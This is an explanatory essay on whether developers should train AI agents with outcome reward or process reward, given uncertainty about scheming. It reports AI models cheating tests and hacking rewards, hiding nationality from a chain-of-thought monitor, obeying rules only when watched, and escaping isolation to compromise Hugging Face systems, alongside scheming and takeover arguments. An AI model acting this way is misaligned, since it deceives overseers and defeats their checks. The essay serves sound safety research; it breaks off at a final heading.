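# Outcome reward or process reward for AI agents: deciding under uncertainty about scheming and under competition

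## What does a developer choose when it sets the reward for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, opening web pages and editing files, and chooses its next action based on the results. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. After the agent attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever preceded a high reward more likely. The developer's choice of what to score is called the reward regime. Under outcome reward, the score depends only on the result of the whole task. Under process reward, an overseer (a person, or another model standing in for one) scores individual steps by whether they look good, regardless of the outcome.

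Developers could choose between outcome reward and process reward on engineering convenience alone if it weren't for one disputed risk. A model trained on results might learn to scheme, which means behaving well in training and tests in order to gain power or freedom later, for goals of its own. Nobody knows how often this would happen. In the simplest version of the problem, outcome reward produces schemers either seldom or often. If it seldom does, a developer that chooses process reward makes its agents weaker for nothing. But a developer that chooses outcome reward may deploy a model that causes irreversible harm if schemers are common. The developer has to choose without knowing which is true. As a rough rule, outcome reward is the better bet while the probability of the harm times its size is less than the value of the capability lost by using process reward.

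### One software bug, scored twice

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a billing program that prints the wrong date on invoices issued near midnight. The agent reads the bug report, searches the code, reproduces the fault, edits a function, runs some tests and submits. The attempt, from request to submission, is an episode, and each move within it is a step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a step as ending wherever the agent receives a reward or a response that it could take into account in its next move, so here each command and its output make up one step.

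To give an outcome reward, the developer runs hidden tests on the submitted code and scores it 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for learning from such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If the agent makes eight attempts and two pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.7, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.6. *My FAULT* (2026), a paper on training agents, points out that GRPO then assigns an attempt's number to every step in it. If all eight attempts fail, their scores are identical and the outcome contributes nothing to learning.

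It is hard to work out which steps earned the result, especially in longer episodes. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, reports that agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In its example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. In the invoice example, an attempt that found the fault but mistyped the repair scores 0, so the correct diagnosis gets no credit. An attempt that guessed which dates the tests would use and returned fixed answers for them scores 1, and training makes that trick more likely next time.

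Under process reward, an overseer reads and scores each step as the agent proposes it. Reproducing the bug before changing the code looks sensible and earns, say, 0.9. A line that hard-codes the test answers looks bad and earns 0, although it would have passed the tests. Credit assignment is easy because each step has its own score. But a strange-looking edit that would have fixed the program also scores badly if the overseer can't see why it would work.

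### Three practices under one name

Researchers use "process" for at least three different practices, and a developer that adopts one does not get the safety effects of the others.

**Marking reasoning steps as right or wrong.** In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had human annotators find the first major mistake in each of a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and all steps from there on as incorrect. Some solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step, including one that stated "there are 2 days in a day". Among solutions with right answers, 12.4% contained at least one wrong step when the model learned by reinforcement directly from right answers, compared with 3.8% when it learned from the step marks. The annotators disagreed enough to leave wide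 ranges around both figures.

Step marking produces reasoning that people can follow and check, but it does not specifically limit what an agent does in the world. If the algorithm adds up step scores across an episode, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, the agent can still be rewarded for an early step that makes later steps easier to score well on. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a coding task where the agent wrote its own tests first and learned to make them trivial to pass.

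**Approving actions without seeing their results.** The overseer judges the proposed invoice patch before it runs, and training never uses the test results. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If its developer optimises total user satisfaction, the assistant gains from nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action on its own, the assistant may still change their preferences, but doing so doesn't increase its reward. The same reasoning applies to tampering with the scoring system. Farquhar and colleagues' training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), is a detailed version of action approval.

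This practice does not limit the model's unseen computation between proposals. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, reports that he long assumed it did. In the version he eventually understood, a model could brainstorm for five hours with no human able to look in and then propose to send one email, provided that it had no contact with the outside world during those hours. He accepts that this removes one route to power-seeking, since training never reinforces a real-world action for its consequences. He also expects the practice to reward proposals that are increasingly good at persuading the auditor. He thinks a capable model would probably acquire preferences about the future anyway, because forecasting what will happen helps it forecast what the auditor will approve. That last objection matters most for scheming, and action approval does not directly answer it.

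**Grading the private chain of thought.** The chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. A developer could penalise the agent whenever this text contains a plan to cheat on the tests, but the model can respond by either dropping the plan or just not writing it down. Farquhar and colleagues built a loan-review task in which the applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the agent's notes for any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to encode the nationality in its notes and use it for the final decision. The two-step task was designed to make this possible, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it would.

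Another reason to distrust the written text is that most of a model's reasoning may happen in the network's activations and never appear in words, as Uesato and colleagues warn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites a case from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor on the model's activations found signs that it was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing of the kind. A developer that rewards clean-looking thoughts risks widening the gap between the model's reasoning and what it writes, and spoiling one of the few places where it might have caught a schemer. Of the three practices, only this one could plausibly leave the developer worse off.

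### From approval to a spectrum

Action approval is older than language-model agents. In December 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing a goal in the world. Christiano acknowledged a drawback. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so a chess-playing agent of this kind would pass over a winning move that its overseer could not appreciate. In return, he hoped that failures would be milder. An overseer who rates carelessly ends up with a half-hearted agent, whereas a designer who specifies a goal slightly wrongly may end up with a capable system working against them.

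*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) extended the contrast from single agents to machine learning systems in general. Stuhlmüller and Byun worked at Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant, and the forum version of their essay credits Christiano and Uesato with most of whatever is new in it. The essay treats the two regimes as ends of a spectrum, with most real systems somewhere in between. Take an AI that advises a business. At the outcome end, its developer trains it on trades, product launches and hires according to the returns they brought. At the process end, the developer trains it to imitate decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged good before the results were known. In between, it imitates decisions that people chose in advance, but an opaque predictor of long-term results picks among several that look about equally good.

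It can be hard to tell where a given system falls between outcome reward and process reward. Uesato and colleagues trained a scoring model only on whether final answers were right, yet its judgements of single steps matched the human step marks 85% of the time and the outcome labels it had learned from 77% of the time. They suspect that this is specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. An agent that manipulates a customer, by contrast, may well get a high rating.

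Outcome reward can also be mistaken for process reward when every step gets a score. *My FAULT* reports that agent developers now score single steps using learned models, extra trial runs or hindsight, and *TRACE* (2026) seeks step-level scores that are as reliable as checking the final result. If a step's score depends on finding out afterwards whether the step helped, the developer is still rewarding outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such scores for this reason. Any regime rewards outcomes if information about how things turned out reaches the score.

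Ought gives two reasons to favour process over outcomes. Some of the most valuable tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. And a strong enough system will eventually game any outcome measure, since a measure can only record that things seem good. Stuhlmüller and Byun also predicted that developers would keep giving in to the pressure to train on outcomes because, on any one metric, training the whole system end to end almost always beats keeping its parts separate and understandable. They hoped that an advanced process-based system could resist by rejecting changes that blurred the role of its parts. One reader of the forum version asked why anyone maintaining such a system would build in that rule when the pressure to optimise for results was so strong. The reader's doubt seems justified so far. In 2022 the essay said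 that process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning. By October 2026, *My FAULT* was describing training from the final reward as the typical way to train agents.

### Hacking the reward, seeking it, and scheming

Reports of misbehaving agents often conflate three things that bear very differently on the developer's choice. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The term describes behaviour, whatever the motive. In an early case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race, behaviour that required no concept of a reward.

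Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for how far a model keeps its grader in mind and adjusts what it does to suit what it thinks that grader will reward. The grader may be the scoring process in training, a test, or a monitor after release. A reward-seeker can do faultless work as long as the grader rewards faultless work. Its reward-seeking shows when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for effect, the user asks for an odd number, a block of metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

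Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward on the current episode. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) reserves the term "schemer" for a model that seeks reward during training because it expects this to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs with similar values. Such a model must have a goal that extends beyond the current episode and believe that behaving well now will serve that goal.

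Three agents working on the invoice bug show the difference:

- The reward hacker returns fixed answers for the test dates, because attempts that did so have scored well before.
- The reward-seeker hunts for the grading script and writes whatever the script checks for.
- The schemer repairs the program properly, as it does every job, because it expects a clean record to earn it wide access that it means to use for something else.

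The schemer's transcript is the best of the three, so a developer can't take a falling count of hacked tests as a sign that scheming is becoming less common.

This does not make the other two harmless. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker may, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the reward process, and Carlsmith agrees but still ranks schemers as the most frightening kind of model. The boundaries between these types are also unclear. Redwood Research argues that motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also includes models that please the grader as a means to some further end, so a schemer under observation counts as a reward-seeker and their measure cannot separate the two. Evidence that training increases reward-seeking is evidence that models are learning to think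 about their graders, which a schemer would need to do, but it falls well short of showing that they have acquired goals to scheme for.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) separates these ingredients experimentally. The researchers gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 several traits, including a goal of helping as many people as possible over time and some knowledge of how oversight works. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to follow company rules that worked against the customer, such as always recommending the more expensive plan. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always obeyed and a model that obeyed only when watched earned the same reward. The model with the implanted traits came to obey far more when watched than when not. A control model without those traits, trained with the same reinforcement learning, showed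 no such difference in two of the three test environments. It showed some difference in the third, which the researchers attributed to ordinary rule-following.

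## How likely is outcome reward to produce a scheming model?

In the Kimi K2.6 experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the model a long-term goal, whereas outcome reward would have to instill one by accident to produce a schemer. The argument that it could is still mostly theoretical. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* breaks that argument into steps that readers can judge separately.

### From long tasks to pretence

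The argument starts with a habit developers want agents to have, which is doing groundwork for a later result. In the invoice task, training strengthens this habit because the agent gets credit for reproducing the fault only if the finished repair passes the tests. The longer the episode, the more the habit has to resemble planning. Carlsmith's example is an agent whose task is to make a lot of money for a company over the next year. It would have to hold an objective for months, predict how customers and competitors will react, and change its plans when they fail. It would probably also know that it is a model, that a developer is training it, and roughly what earns reward. Carlsmith calls this knowledge situational awareness and expects it by default in advanced agents that work on the live internet, because it helps them do the job.

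Being good at planning doesn't determine what a model plans for. Scheming only makes sense for a model that cares about something after the episode ends, and the argument that outcome reward produces such a model is weaker. Goals may not come with time limits, so if training makes a model want working software, it may also want the software to work next month, when no reward depends on it. Carlsmith thinks that rewarding long projects makes this more likely. But nothing that happens after scoring affects the reward. Whenever a long-term goal leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit, training weakens the goal, and developers could strengthen this effect by adding training situations that tempt the model to do so.

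An episode may also be longer than the developer thinks. Carlsmith defines it as the period over which training in fact pushes the model to do well, and this may extend past the point where the developer gives the reward. He cites a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents learned to optimise across episodes under a training method that looked short-sighted.

A model could acquire a long-term goal in two ways. The goal might appear by chance, survive because it happens to produce good work, and start to motivate pretence once the model understands that it is in training. Or training might create the goal because it motivates pretence, since any long-term goal would give a model that already understands its situation a reason to score well. But training changes a model in tiny increments, each of which has to improve the reward, and a partly formed long-term goal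 may not improve it. Carlsmith regards this as a serious objection to the second possibility but not a decisive one, since people once had similar doubts about whether eyes could evolve.

Suppose a coding agent has come to want as much computing power as possible spent on proving theorems. Training will change the agent if it neglects the invoice bug to pursue this goal, so it has a reason to repair the bug, which may let it keep the goal until someone gives it more freedom. This reasoning works only if good behaviour during training protects the goal and the agent later gains enough power to make the wait worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks neither is obvious. Training keeps adjusting the agent after it starts to pretend, and if its goals are tangled up with its skills and habits, they will probably shift too. Any long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour, so the reward does nothing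 to keep this particular one in place. Even if the goal survives, the agent's chance of escaping control may be too small or too distant to justify waiting.

A model could have other reasons to pretend. It might expect future AIs to share its values, or it might value its own survival whatever happens to its other goals. Carlsmith thinks some of these stories are more speculative and others apply only to models with narrower sorts of goals.

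The argument for scheming rests largely on counting goals. A model whose goal is to prove theorems, make electricity cheap or keep existing would fix the bug if it expected good behaviour to bring it power later. Far fewer goals lead a model to fix it for the sake of correct invoices. If training picked at random from all the goals that produce good scores, a schemer would seem the more likely result. But training doesn't pick at random, and a schemer has to spend time and attention working out why pretending serves its goal and checking for chances to defect, while an honest model can spend them on the task. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage that a schemer's goal can be simpler. Developers might be able to increase the disadvantage by tightening time limits, making the model reason in readable notes, or making real chances to escape hard to tell from traps.

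The weakest step in the argument that outcome reward produces a scheming model is the one from planning to a goal that outlasts the episode, because outcome reward requires planning but never directly requires such a goal. The step from a long-term goal to pretence also has gaps in theory, but the Kimi model's disobedience when unwatched gives it some support.

### Harm from a model that only wants reward

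Outcome reward could also cause irreversible harm without producing a schemer. In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, by reinforcement learning on human feedback and other performance measures across many difficult tasks. Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so Alex sometimes scores higher by telling them what they want to hear or making its work look better than it is. Alex plans well and understands how Magma scores it, so training pushes it to find these cases while appearing safe at all times. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

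In the lab, the damage is small. Then Magma deploys many copies of Alex to do scientific research faster than people can follow, while still rewarding Alex according to whether things seem to be going well. At some point Alex can get more reward by taking control of the scoring, and stopping people from taking it back, than by pleasing its evaluators. Cotra argues that taking control would also help Alex if it had some other goal. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, she expects Alex would become more patient.

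She concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training scales far enough to produce them, and the companies guard against everyday misbehaviour but take at most basic precautions against takeover. She finds the scaling assumption plausible. She says she doesn't necessarily believe the other two, and adopts them to see what would happen without serious precautions. Her conclusion is therefore not a forecast for a careful company.

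Cotra's story matters for p, the probability that a model trained with outcome reward causes the large harm. A developer has to count harm from reward-seekers as well as from schemers, since outcome reward could produce either.

### From cheating on a test to breaking other rules

Models quickly learn a shortcut if training rewards it. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark study of ways to prevent reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems. The model could earn its reward by solving the problem or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without being told to cheat, it began overwriting the function in every run after about 80 to 100 training steps, and it cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation environment.

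Much larger agents cheat too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measured how often seven agents used them. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Five of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. They cheated less when the datasets were larger, perhaps because an honest solution is easier to find with more data. Prompting them to care about valid results did not reliably reduce cheating. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, also found frequent cheating, but the framing of the task, the agent's permissions and the grader's behaviour all affected the measurements. Both benchmarks test finished agents, so they can't show how much of the cheating comes from outcome reward.

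Agents that cheat often know they are cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification. Some agents also saw a history of failure or a threat of shutdown. In 97% of the episodes where an agent cheated, it recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 34% it called its own approach a hack or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether it would be caught. A schemer would also think about being caught, but these agents had a test to pass, and nothing in the result suggests they were planning beyond that.

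Cheating on tests would matter more if it made a model worse in other ways. Anthropic has tested this, according to Financiarul, a Romanian news site that relayed a Fortune article of October 2026. Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes that let it collect the reward without doing the work. After repeated reward for these shortcuts, the model was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. Financiarul gives no rates, so its account is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size. The model may have acquired a general disposition to break rules for a score, or it may have learned only that the people who build its simulations reward whatever works. Neither is a long-term goal, but the general disposition would make an agent more dangerous outside the lab.

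Developers can't easily avoid teaching such lessons. Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other models to set up and monitor them. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, says checking every scenario for unintended solutions has become harder as reinforcement learning has grown.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about reward

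In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and notes that the models had reduced safeguards. Much of the later argument concerns how the test was scored.

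Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring. According to Financiarul's account of their analysis, an agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose a correct-looking answer scores 1, any failure scores 0, and cheating goes undetected with probability q. Admitting failure then scores 0 and cheating scores q on average, so cheating has the higher expected score even if q is only 0.05. A penalty for caught cheating would change this calculation, though penalties bring problems of their own. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

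EHO Musings, a commentator's newsletter, similarly points out that declaring failure earned nothing and that the agents had no other way to end the task. It also quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that the grader never checked whether an agent had used the proper solution. The agents were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and their scores did not improve. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which draws on an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, adds that most agents wanted information about the scorer, which isn't the same as having a way to defeat it. The agents' behaviour looks like reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, because the agents acted on what they believed about the grader.

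It is less clear how the agents came to care about the grader. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that the incident happened during training, because OpenAI's timeline mentioned a training run and a reward signal. He thought this might explain what went wrong. OpenAI later said the models were undergoing evaluations. If so, the scores didn't change the models during the incident. Knox's reading then explains what the agents stood to gain, but their tendency to chase a score must have come from elsewhere, most plausibly earlier training.

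Financiarul reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face to hide their cheating. But they did this to protect their current score, and in doing so drew the whole industry's attention. A schemer would have had good reason to fail the test honestly and keep a clean record. The incident can't rule out schemers, though, since a successful one would have left no trace in it.

Commentators disagree about how reassuring this is. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the episode far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that the test environment was flawed and that AIs have cheated on benchmarks for years, but objects to calling the event anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue. Christiano compared it with a takeover attempt. According to the summary published with his November 2026 lectures in Toronto,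 the incident followed almost the same course, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

Those two missing elements are a large part of what makes scheming frightening, so the incident is weak evidence that outcome reward produces schemers. It is much better evidence that agents chasing a score can do serious damage without scheming, which also raises p.

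### What the published estimates are about

Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% is the only published one here that is specifically about scheming. It is his probability that a model does well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The model he imagines is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long, real-world tasks. He also assumes that developers lack strong tools for reading a model's internal computation. He says he is "pulling a number from my gut" and has no quantitative model behind it. He thinks shorter tasks, or more adversarial training before the model understands its situation, could reduce the risk, and that more powerful models increase it. A schemer might still fail, so the probability of harm would be lower.

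Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. His two main reasons are that AI systems that automate AI research could accelerate progress very quickly, and that developers currently use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. He thinks such training could motivate agents to seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward. The figures are "all-things-considered", so they already allow for the possibility that progress is slow or that developers respond well.

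His November figures are higher. In the first lecture he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability would be much lower, because he didn't expect them to build it that way, but he still called the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He said that no quantitative model or comparable class of past events could settle the number. In an interview published a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

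Part of the rise since September seems to come from the speed of progress. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration in AI research from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data he called low-confidence. Sustained acceleration would bring dangerous capabilities sooner, but it is weak evidence about how outcome reward affects a model's goals. Infobae also relays Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo considered it cynical to leave it at that.

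Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given an estimate of similar magnitude for a different event, human extinction. He told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

The economist Daron Acemoglu has a less alarming explanation for the same events. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times), he argues that laboratories optimise their models for narrow metrics such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. Each round of training adjusts the whole model to a new metric, and he suspects that this overfits the model and unpredictably damages its behaviour elsewhere. He therefore attributes the events to malfunction rather than to models seeking control. He recommends metrics that are harder to game and models that focus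 on narrow applications, and sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored".

Other sceptics prefer a simpler account. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that developers had built agents to find software exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments, and that the agents did what they were asked. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that the test's makers had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them. It also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which considers goal-driven behaviour, as distinct from malicious intent, perhaps the largest risk from such systems.

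Acemoglu and Christiano agree that rewarding models for high scores teaches them to misbehave to get those scores, but they disagree about whether better training and monitoring would fix this. If Acemoglu is right, a better metric removes most of the bad behaviour. If models have learned to reason about their graders, a better metric may teach some of them to hide it more carefully. The imagined check in the Hugging Face test is weak evidence against Acemoglu's view, because no actual score rewarded the agents for getting past it. But they might have picked up the habit from earlier metrics, as his account would predict. Acemoglu gives no probability, and his reassurance depends on improvements that developers may not make.

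### A range for p

Splitting p into parts makes it easier to estimate from these figures. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, urges people to separate whether AI agents could disempower humanity from whether they would be motivated to. A third part is whether monitoring and other defences fail to stop them. The table gives illustrative probabilities for a leading developer that keeps using outcome reward for three years, taking the large harm to be a permanent loss of human control. Each probability is conditional on the parts to its left.

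| View | Agents become capable enough | They have a motive | Defences fail | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | about 1% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 6% |
| Alarmed | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | about 29% |

The middle row uses Carlsmith's 25% for the motive, although his figure covers only scheming. The sceptical row is for someone who thinks that training seldom produces long-term goals and that Acemoglu's account is right for most cheating. The alarmed row adds a large allowance for Cotra's story, in which a model that only wants reward also has a motive to take control. For capability, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Someone who accepts that would probably put the three-year figure above a half, and someone who expects slower progress would put it lower.

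A defensible range for p is therefore about 1% to 30% over three years, with a middle value of about 6%. Christiano's 15% is within this range, although it covers the whole industry and a single developer's share would be smaller. His coin-flip estimate is outside the range because it assumes the fastest possible development. Reaching it in the table would require near certainty about capability and 0.7 for each of the other parts. For current agents, p should be much lower, unless they are already capable of taking control.

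Most of the range's width comes from the probability of a motive, which rises sixfold between the sceptical and alarmed rows, while the probabilities for capability and for failed defences each rise a little more than twofold. Nobody has a record of past cases to count. Tests can't provide a reliable estimate either, because a schemer would pass them, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Financiarul cites an evaluation by Apollo Research in which GPT-6 Astra noted in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in about 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how much reasoning it did. A developer that sees a new model misbehave less often in tests can't tell whether the model is safer or better at noticing the tests.

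Agreement among the forecasters shouldn't narrow the range much. Carlsmith takes the terms "schemer" and "training game" from Cotra, so their arguments are not independent. The parts of the calculation are not independent either, because more capable agents would probably have more to gain from scheming and be harder to stop. This could push p above the simple product.

The p of 6% mostly reflects uncertainty about whether outcome reward generally produces dangerous motives. Developers use similar training methods, so if it produces them in one company's agents, it probably does so in many others'. The 6% therefore does not mean that six developers in a hundred would end up with a dangerous model.

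## Does process reward lower that risk?

Switching to process reward lowers the risk only if r, the share of p that remains after the switch, is below 1. If r is 0.2, the switch removes four fifths of the risk. If r is above 1, the switch makes the model more dangerous. Nobody has measured r. The nearest evidence comes from a few small experiments on action approval, which Farquhar and colleagues ran to test MONA and published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

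### What MONA takes out of the objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to pick, at every step, the action that leads to the highest total reward from there to the end of the episode. At step i, the agent learns to maximise

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the last step,

where rᵢ is the reward for the current step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The later terms teach the agent to plan. They give an action credit for whatever it makes possible afterwards, whether or not anyone understands the connection.

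MONA drops every term except the first, which makes the optimisation myopic, or short-sighted. On its own, this would leave the invoice agent with no reason to reproduce the bug before repairing it. So the overseer adds a second term, called approval, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent then learns to maximise

rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ,

the immediate reward plus the approval. The overseer can take as long as it likes over the approval. It can ask the agent to explain itself, run a prediction market or commission a research project. But it must not wait to see what the action did.

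The coding task that Farquhar and colleagues used shows the effect. The agent reads a problem in English, writes ten tests for it, then writes code to pass those tests. A second model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the difficult cases, and this score has a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. For example, a demanding set of tests might earn 0.1 and the agent's code might then pass seven of the ten, for a total of 0.8. Ten trivially easy tests are also correct, so they would earn 0.1 too, and the code would pass them all, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total, which pushes the agent towards easy tests. MONA trains that step only on the score for the tests, which is 0.1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

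MONA doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the tests are bad. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting a cheat and changing the reward so that it no longer works, which does nothing about cheats they can't recognise. MONA gives no credit for a plan, good or bad, whose benefits come only later, unless the overseer thinks in advance that its steps are worth taking. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, most oversight research tries to widen the range of strategies that people understand, whereas MONA tries to keep the agent within that range. The agent therefore also misses good strategies that nobody understands, which makes it less capable.

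Theorem 3.1 of the paper formalizes this argument using a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and the thing affects the agent's score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the current action affects the current state and, through it, every later state, and each state affects a reward that counts towards the score. So the agent has a control incentive over all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but later rewards don't count towards the score for that action, so the agent has a control incentive over only the current state, the current reward and the current approval.

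Approval is on that list, so the agent still gains by getting the overseer to overrate a step, but it no longer gains by acting now to make a later evaluation easier. The theorem is about the training signal. It doesn't settle what goals the trained model will have, and the case for scheming depends on those goals.

### What happened in the experiments

For the coding task, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, ten times under each regime. The regimes used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the code counted toward the test-writing step. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this prompt affected training in subtle ways.

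The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than the MONA agents but did much worse on held-out tests, which measured real quality. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its function returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Both agents tried easy tests during training, but only the ordinary agent settled on them.

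In the loan task, the agent had to accept or reject an application based on its own summary, which the monitor checked for mentions of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents came close to this ceiling, and ordinary agents went above it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinary agent's decisions therefore depended on nationality, even though the monitor almost never flagged a problem.

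The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and score almost twice as much. The researchers varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which the agent maximises reward. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often.

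The longest safe horizon depended on the cheat. When the agent needed two or three boxes to cover the camera, it could plan further ahead before it started cheating. A developer can't use this to choose a horizon, because they won't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes. A short horizon also doesn't rule out longer cheats, because the agent can stumble on one if the preparation for it happens to pay off early.

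The researchers also added random error to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without any cheating. In another test, they started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the cheat in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the task. Because this agent already knew the cheat, the result suggests that MONA works by changing which behavior is rewarded, rather than by keeping the agent from finding the cheat.

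These results are encouraging, but Farquhar and colleagues designed each task to have a profitable cheat that took several steps. The camera task also favored MONA, because they computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the simulated overseer had the right answer. The two language-model tasks are better evidence of how MONA works with crude approval, since one overseer ignored test coverage and the other checked only for mentions of nationality. But both tasks have just two steps, while real agent episodes have dozens.

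A fourth task couldn't show whether MONA helps, because ordinary reinforcement learning didn't settle on a way to cheat in it. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, but it still shows that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't find every profitable cheat.

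### Approval that depends on results

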